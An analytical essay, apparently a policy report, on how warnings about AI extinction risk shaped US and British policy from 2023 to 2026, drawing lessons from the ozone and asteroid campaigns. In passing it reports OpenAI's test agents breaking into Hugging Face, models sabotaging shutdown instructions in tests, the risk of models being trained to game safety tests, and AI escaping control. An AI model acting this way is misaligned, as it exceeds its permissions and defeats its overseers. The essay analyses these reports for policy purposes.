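The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this argument to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory paused. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing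 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced systems.

Later campaigns asked for more. In their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international agreement to stop developing advanced AI altogether. The next month the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. A documentary, *The AI Doc*, opened in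 American cinemas in March 2026.

The warning with the largest recorded audience was a post on X. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up shares in the company, wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). That is ten times the number of households that received Carl Sagan's article on nuclear winter, although a view is counted when the post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it.

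Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. Asteroid researchers could count craters on the Moon, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5 per cent, though estimates varied very widely. Coxon was right that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but he made them sound more united than they are.

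### What governments did

| Date | Warning or incident | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | Pause letter and extinction statement | Britain promises £100 million for an AI taskforce |
| October–November 2023 | | President Biden orders safety reporting; Britain hosts the Bletchley summit and opens its institute |
| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
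| July 2025 | | The Senate rejects a ban on state AI rules |
| September–October 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the superintelligence statement | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws; New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| September–October 2026 | Coxon's resignation | AI companies sign a voluntary accord; Trump creates a task force |
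| November–December 2026 | | Members of Congress publish stronger proposals |

### Britain's safety institute

Britain is the clearest case of a warning that led to a policy change. In March 2023 its government published a plan for light regulation that said little about catastrophe, and in April it promised the money for the taskforce. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later, and Sunak announced an international summit the following week. In October he quoted the extinction statement when he announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet.

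Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted a warning in the speech that announced the government's response, which is strong evidence that public warnings influenced policy. However, the government had funded the taskforce before the extinction statement appeared, though a month after the pause letter. The effect of the public warnings is also hard to separate from that of company heads, who were telling Sunak much the same thing in private.

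There were other causes too. ChatGPT had made most governments pay attention to AI, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead in both developing and regulating it. These causes better explain why he held an AI summit than why he set up an institute to study the dangers, so the campaign deserves a good deal of credit for the institute. But the institute was cheap, tested models with the companies' cooperation, and had no power to block a model.

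At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but agreed to no limits on it. The same week, the United States announced its own safety institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which lasted less than fifteen months, required companies to tell the government about safety tests on their most powerful models. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. The story recalls Reagan's reaction to *The Day After*, but the White House had been working on AI for months.

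### California and New York

In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped sponsor a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, pay for outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

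Newsom then asked experts for advice, and their June 2025 report helped shape a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Companies could accept the bill more easily because several already published safety plans.

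*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out three days after California's legislature gave SB 53 its final approval, so the book could at most have influenced the governor's decision to sign it. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act earlier, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

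These laws survived attempts in Washington to override them. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Warnings of extinction had little to do with that vote, since Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the ban, was mainly concerned with protecting children and musicians.

### Congress after the resignation

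Coxon's post succeeded at agenda setting. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked for a special session on AI, and others proposed a new committee.

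A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject.

The post deserves less credit than The News International gives it for uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill, after years of hearings had failed to do so. Two days after the post appeared, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week, so they had probably been working on it already. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced their plan for government testing of advanced AI a year earlier. After the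 post, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Congress passed no law restricting advanced AI before the November 2026 elections. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate proposals, including one to ban superintelligence (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). House committees passed eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and the House had only a few working days left before the elections. Members also disagreed about what to do (Nix, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, 2026).

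The White House responded faster, although Trump had called the danger a "hoax". On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated and companies could "self-police". He also said he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to Washington, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord. Each company promised to strengthen its internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding".

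The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, and Johnson's response to the alarm connects the two. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But those fears were also about jobs and data centres, the huge computing plants that many communities were fighting. The elections were five weeks away, and some company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were themselves calling for a slowdown. The warning probably hastened the meeting, but an administration facing that much discontent might have held one anyway.

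The companies' promise was voluntary, so it was not a policy change, but the task force that followed comes closer to one. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. By early December the task force had told developers to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The companies had already promised to use auditors, and the deadline makes it harder for them to neglect that promise.

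### Was the Hugging Face break-in a focusing event?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in partly fits Birkland's strict definition, because it was sudden and showed that a kind of harm was possible. But the immediate victim was a technology company, and most people did not experience the harm directly.

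The break-in cannot explain why the FRONTIER Act exists, because Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already published a draft by 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July, with rules on outside audits and reporting serious incidents. The break-in may have affected the final text or won the bill support. When Obernolte announced the bill, he spoke of protecting Americans from catastrophic risk, but also of giving developers clear rules and keeping the country's lead in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

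The larger political reaction came in September, after Coxon's post, when the break-in had already made the warning easier to believe. Reuters mentioned rogue agents in its account of the alarm in Congress, and safety groups cited the summer's incidents when they asked senators for binding standards. Even Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies and dislikes talk of extinction, accepted that an AI might hack its way out of a secure system, because it was already happening. The break-in worked a little like the ozone hole, by giving people something concrete to connect with a forecast, but it does not seem to have been enough by itself.

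California responded by suing OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack had been a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. If the state wins, companies might change how they behave without any new law.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, three proposals had overtaken the earlier ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

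| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive rule | No binding federal safety standards | Official approval before release | Binding standards and possible limits on how fast AI improves |
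| Support | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |
| Stage | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, consider the draft SAFE AI Act the toughest proposal. It would let CAISI require companies to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research, which might amount to a ban on fully automating it. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

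The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), ten weeks after Coxon's post and four months after the break-in. Either could have influenced it. The announcement also came just after elections that will give Democrats control of Congress in January, which made ambitious proposals more worthwhile.

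The same problem arises with the most striking change since the summer. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, while none of the three new proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues see a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not joined the new version, and many Democrats had disliked the override from the start. A Democratic sponsor writing for a Democratic Congress had good reason to drop it even if nobody had resigned from Anthropic.

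None of the three is law. Any of them would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to overcome a veto. So far, one Republican has publicly backed one draft.

### What the public wants

Americans were uneasy about AI well before the warnings of 2026. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for that position, so its choice of question deserves some caution.

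In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Two thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

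Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61 per cent of the Republicans it polled also wanted more. Overall support for more regulation had risen by six points since December 2025. If each poll reached about 1,000 people, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about four points, so the rise is probably real. The rise began too early to show the effect of any one warning.

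These polls measured whether people wanted more safety or regulation, but not what they would give up for it. Navigator also found that AI still mattered less to people than inflation and the economy. That may not prevent action, since the ozone treaty did not need strong public pressure, but politicians who oppose regulation may lose little public support as a result.

### Is the talk of extinction hype?

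Some critics think the warnings help AI companies, and others think they would cripple them.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna belong to the first group. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that predictions of doom and of paradise both advertise AI by making it sound immensely powerful. This is a reasonable suspicion about company heads who signed the extinction statement and kept building AI, but it doesn't explain well why Coxon gave up shares to speak out, or why Yudkowsky and Soares want the companies to stop. The Pentagon, a very large potential customer, rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

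Bender also signed a reply to the 2023 pause letter with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, all researchers on the harms of AI. They objected that imagined future disasters were drawing attention away from companies' exploitation of workers and from biased systems already in use. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered in 2023 that societies can deal with several risks at once. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, also objects to science-fiction scenarios, arguing that they mostly express fear and do not help anyone find realistic policies.

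The evidence on public opinion favours Hendrycks. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) likewise reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under control. But Congress has limited time, so warnings of extinction could still distract lawmakers from present harms, as critics argue.

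A third accusation is that large companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that only they can afford to follow. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng said this in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and the laws that California and New York passed apply mainly to the largest developers.

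Anthropic's lobbying gives critics stronger grounds for a different complaint. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. If Anthropic's interests shaped the draft, they led it to ask for too little regulation. The draft is a good reason to distrust a company's proposals, but not evidence that its employees are wrong about the danger.

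Trump and Johnson make the opposite objection, that slowing down would let China take the lead. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence nobody can control would be just as deadly whichever country built it, so any halt must be international. This answers the objection in principle, but their proposal therefore depends on a treaty that does not exist.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and criticised people who treated it like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject much of the argument on both sides. They agree with people who warn about AI that it will transform society and keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, which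 would limit how fast AI could change anything. They complain that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief in an all-powerful superintelligence and so concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, so that society can withstand harm from AI even when safeguards on the models fail.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the warners mainly about whether AI will soon be able to do AI research without people, which could greatly speed up progress. They accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, but they see much less progress on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, so a good enough paper could prove them wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would not want to wait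 for that, because they think that by the time an AI can do such research well, it may be too late to stop it.

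## Which lessons transfer to advanced AI, and which do not?

The older cases are a better guide to getting an AI law passed than to judging whether it would be enough. Campaigners can copy the ozone and asteroid researchers by making modest requests, preparing them early and supporting an official assessment. But lessons that depend on agreed numbers transfer badly, because nobody can calculate the danger from AI the way chemists calculated chlorine reactions or astronomers calculate an orbit.

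### Ask for something specific and affordable

The asteroid search and the spray-can ban were small requests, while Sagan wanted governments to scrap most of their nuclear weapons. In the AI debate, the small requests are for safety tests, outside audits and incident reports, and the large one is to stop building more powerful systems.

American voters prefer the modest requests. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies.

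| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The survey question described a ban that would last until research proved the systems safe. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, which is almost the same policy. Many people who like the idea of a ban therefore seem willing to accept standards instead.

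The wording of a request also matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservatives distrusted "more regulation" but were more open to specific measures, such as government testing and an off switch.

An affordable measure can still be too weak, as the 1987 ozone treaty was. Governments had time to tighten it because the ozone layer was thinning gradually. AI campaigners who expect a similarly gradual danger can reasonably start by calling for audits. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the first superintelligence to escape control would leave no time to pass a stronger law, so they would see a weak law as little progress. But even the halt they want would need inspectors and legal powers to enforce it, and a modest law could create both.

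### Have a proposal ready before the event

Morrison's group had already designed a search for asteroids by the time the comet struck Jupiter. AI campaigners and legislators have followed this example. A draft of the FRONTIER Act was public before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress has not yet passed it, but NASA also took four years after the comet to commit to a search.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate advocate, offers another explanation. It uses the writer Roman Krznaric's idea that rapid change requires a crisis, new ideas and a disruptive movement all at once. On this view, AI safety has the ideas and has had something like a crisis, but lacks a broad movement. The older cases only partly support this, since asteroid researchers had no mass movement and the Montreal Protocol did not depend on one. A movement probably matters more when powerful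 companies would lose a lot, as they would under strict climate policy.

The event must also support the proposal. An impact on Jupiter was an obvious reason to look for objects that might hit Earth. The Hugging Face break-in is easier to dispute as a reason for regulation, because it happened during a test and, as the essay notes, some people said the developers had deliberately switched off the guardrails. Supporters of regulation can answer that the agents still attacked a real company.

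The government's response did little to settle such arguments. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action, but the White House decided not to publish its new framework for evaluating advanced AI. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the government's tests would catch similar behaviour.

### Build an official assessment

The ozone negotiators could rely on the 1986 international assessment because officials on all sides accepted it. AI already has an equivalent in the regular scientific review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, with Yoshua Bengio as its chair. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated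 an adviser, but the experts made the final decisions about the contents. The United Nations also has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has produced a *Preliminary Report*.

The Bengio report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. This may help governments that disagree about policy to accept the science. A more serious limitation is that nobody can yet calculate what a given policy would achieve. Modellers could tell the ozone negotiators whether weaker controls would be enough, but nobody can tell Congress how much an outside audit would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

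Governments could still say in advance what finding would lead them to act, as American officials did about spray cans. A government could promise, for example, to block the release of any model that repeatedly broke out of a secure system in independent tests. Officials could agree on this without agreeing on the probability of extinction. They would have to choose the tests carefully, because a company might train its models to pass without making them safer.

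### Give a range instead of the worst case

Sagan gave *Parade* readers the coldest temperature in the range from the TTAPS study of nuclear winter, and critics used such choices against him for years. A more honest warning about AI would give the range of expert estimates, but these are harder to interpret than estimates of the smoke from a nuclear war.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, on one version of the question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Half the researchers therefore answered 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least about 27 per cent (2 × 16.2 − 5). A warning that quotes only the median, or only the most worried researchers, hides this disagreement. A warning that gives the full range should also explain that the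 numbers are personal judgements rather than measurements.

Dates and thresholds also need care. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that the fight was not already lost. Sagan made a similar mistake when he put the threshold for nuclear winter at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and AI researchers who name the year when machines will overtake people may be repeating it.

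Honesty about counterarguments may make a warning less persuasive, at least at first. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test on about 570 Americans. Each gave a probability that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read an argument, and answered again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it.

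The appeal to expert opinion did worst. It gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believed, less than half the participants' median of 11 per cent, so it may have reassured some of them. But the test was small and noisy, and participants found a dummy argument about AI and music about as compelling as the real ones. The test is therefore a weak reason to leave out counterarguments, especially since opponents will raise them anyway.

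### Keep the scientist apart from the campaigner

Sagan's campaign for disarmament gave its opponents a reason to distrust the science of nuclear winter. Rowland, an ozone researcher, also argued publicly for controls on CFCs, but large panels wrote the official ozone assessments, and the NRDC handled the petitions and lawsuits.

Bengio has both roles in AI, since he chairs the international report but also signed the extinction statement and supported California's SB 1047. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he gave some views as an AI researcher and not as chair. Few readers will remember the distinction, so the report's hundred other contributors are probably a better safeguard.

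Some campaigners now pay other people to deliver their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one video that the group paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. The payments may make viewers suspicious. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* gives the example of a group that warns about lung cancer with money from a tobacco company. ControlAI's conflict of interest is much milder, because it has no product to protect, but viewers should still know who paid for the video.

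AI differs most from the older cases in that some of the people giving the warnings run the companies that build it. DuPont gave the public no such warning about its own product in 1975. A manufacturer's warning about its own product should carry extra weight, because it could hurt sales or invite regulation. But if the company keeps building the product, people have reason to doubt that the warning is sincere. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

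Companies can make their warnings more believable by giving something up. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by about six weeks, to January. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider a 60-to-90-day wait before significantly more capable models help improve later ones. Johnson Wax went much further in 1975 by giving up CFCs altogether, but it could switch to cheaper gases. Six weeks is a small sacrifice, though it could hurt Anthropic if its rivals do not slow down too.

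### Agree on rules for raising the alarm

After the scare over asteroid 1997 XF11, astronomers agreed on how to check and announce a possible impact. Companies, governments and reporters have no shared scale for AI risks like the astronomers' Torino scale for impact risks. The most widely seen warning about AI was a former employee's post on X.

The rules would transfer best to incidents that have already happened. A standard report on an AI that broke out of a test could cover what the system did, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone outside the company had confirmed the account. In the Hugging Face case, such a report might have settled the argument about the guardrails sooner. As a first step, California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state.

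AI risks are harder to forecast than asteroid impacts. Any competent astronomer can recalculate an orbit from published observations, but much of the evidence about an unreleased AI model stays inside the company that made it. There is also no method for calculating that a model has, say, a 1 in 32 chance of escaping control.

Rules that require warnings to be checked before they are made public can also look like a cover-up. Andrea Milani faced that accusation over an asteroid with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth, even though no money was at stake. An AI company would have money at stake, so it would get far less trust if it asked worried employees to wait for a review. The reviewers would have to be independent and work to a deadline, and employees would need the right to speak publicly after that deadline.

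### What makes AI a harder case, and what makes it easier

| How AI differs from the older cases | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| No agreed physical model | Harder, because sceptics can reject a forecast without finding a mistake in it |
| Large benefits and no simple substitute | Harder, especially with companies and governments |
| Some of the people warning also build it | Mixed |
| Rival states may gain by continuing | Harder |
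| A warning event may be ambiguous or too late | Harder |
| People can use AI and have seen films about it going wrong | Easier |
| Researchers can test some of the dangerous behaviour now | Easier |

People who gave up CFC hair spray could buy a pump spray, but nothing obvious would replace an AI that did research or wrote software. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that nobody ever said fossil fuels would cure cancer, as people say of AI. But voters may be less impressed by such promises than companies and governments are. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy.

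Competition is a more serious obstacle. If one country cut its CFC production, the total fell by that amount, but stopping one AI developer might achieve little if the others carried on. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If four stop, it is still 10 per cent. A developer that stops alone gives up all its own benefits and still faces most of the danger. If all five would fail for the same reason, such as a shared flaw in how they train their models, one withdrawal would not reduce the risk at all. A government could therefore fully believe the warning and still refuse to stop alone.

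That is an argument for an international agreement, which would at least involve few parties. The climate essay counts a handful of leading laboratories and one or two dozen countries that matter, so AI resembles CFCs more than fossil fuels in this respect. But the advantage may not last. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research group, who argue that as the number of developers grows, controlling what they build becomes less feasible, so societies should also prepare to withstand the harm.

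The essay also warns against assuming that China will never cooperate. Climate campaigners long saw it as an obstacle, and it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. This is only mildly encouraging, because China profits from solar panels but would have to forgo profits to slow down AI. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

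Waiting for proof is also riskier with AI. The ozone layer could recover slowly once CFC releases stopped, but if an AI permanently escaped control, there might be no one able to correct the mistake. Still, without some measurable sign of danger, governments cannot easily tell an early warning from a false alarm, and they cannot halt a valuable technology every time someone is worried.

Laboratory tests may help with this. Nobody could stage a nuclear war to see how high the smoke would rise, but researchers can order an AI model to shut down and see whether it does. The AI Policy Institute notes that some leading models have sabotaged such instructions in controlled tests. Other researchers can repeat these tests and debate the results, though the results do not prove that a more powerful model would do the same in the real world.

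### Does talk of extinction put people off?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and the others for the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They also worry about catastrophe, and hope that laws against everyday harms will reduce that risk too. Independent audits, for example, could protect children from harmful chatbots and also reveal more dangerous behaviour.

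An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. The study had no control group and did not check whether anyone signed anything. The abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", when it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with political action, which casts some doubt on the paper's advice.

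A study by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gives more reason to doubt that advice. They told workers that AI might transform the economy as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

Trippenbach and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that fear of extinction does not easily become a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all those polled, did not list AI. Perhaps they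 did not really believe it, or saw nothing that politicians could do.

People had become easier to convince by the summer of 2026, after the study by Trippenbach and colleagues. For its second round of focus groups, Engagious replaced the warnings from company leaders with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had dismissed catastrophe as speculation now found it plausible. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script too, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer canvasser also reported that people had become more willing to discuss extinction over about six months. People who open the door to a political canvasser are not a random sample, but this account is consistent with the focus groups.

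A detailed argument can also persuade some audiences, especially interested newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a moderator raised objections. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 points among people who knew little about the subject, but none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, so the results don't show how the general public would respond. The study also had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it.

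The editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, also worried about distraction from present harms and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such distraction occurs by comparing people who read five news items about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI with a control group that read none. All the groups rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, and the extinction stories did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

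One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason Americans gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more.

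Campaigners therefore don't have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about everyday harms, and a real incident seems to help connect the two. They may also need less public passion than Trippenbach and colleagues assume, since the Montreal Protocol succeeded without it. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas AI companies would have to give up some of their most valuable products, so strong public support may matter more for AI.

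### Nuclear war, nuclear winter or neither?

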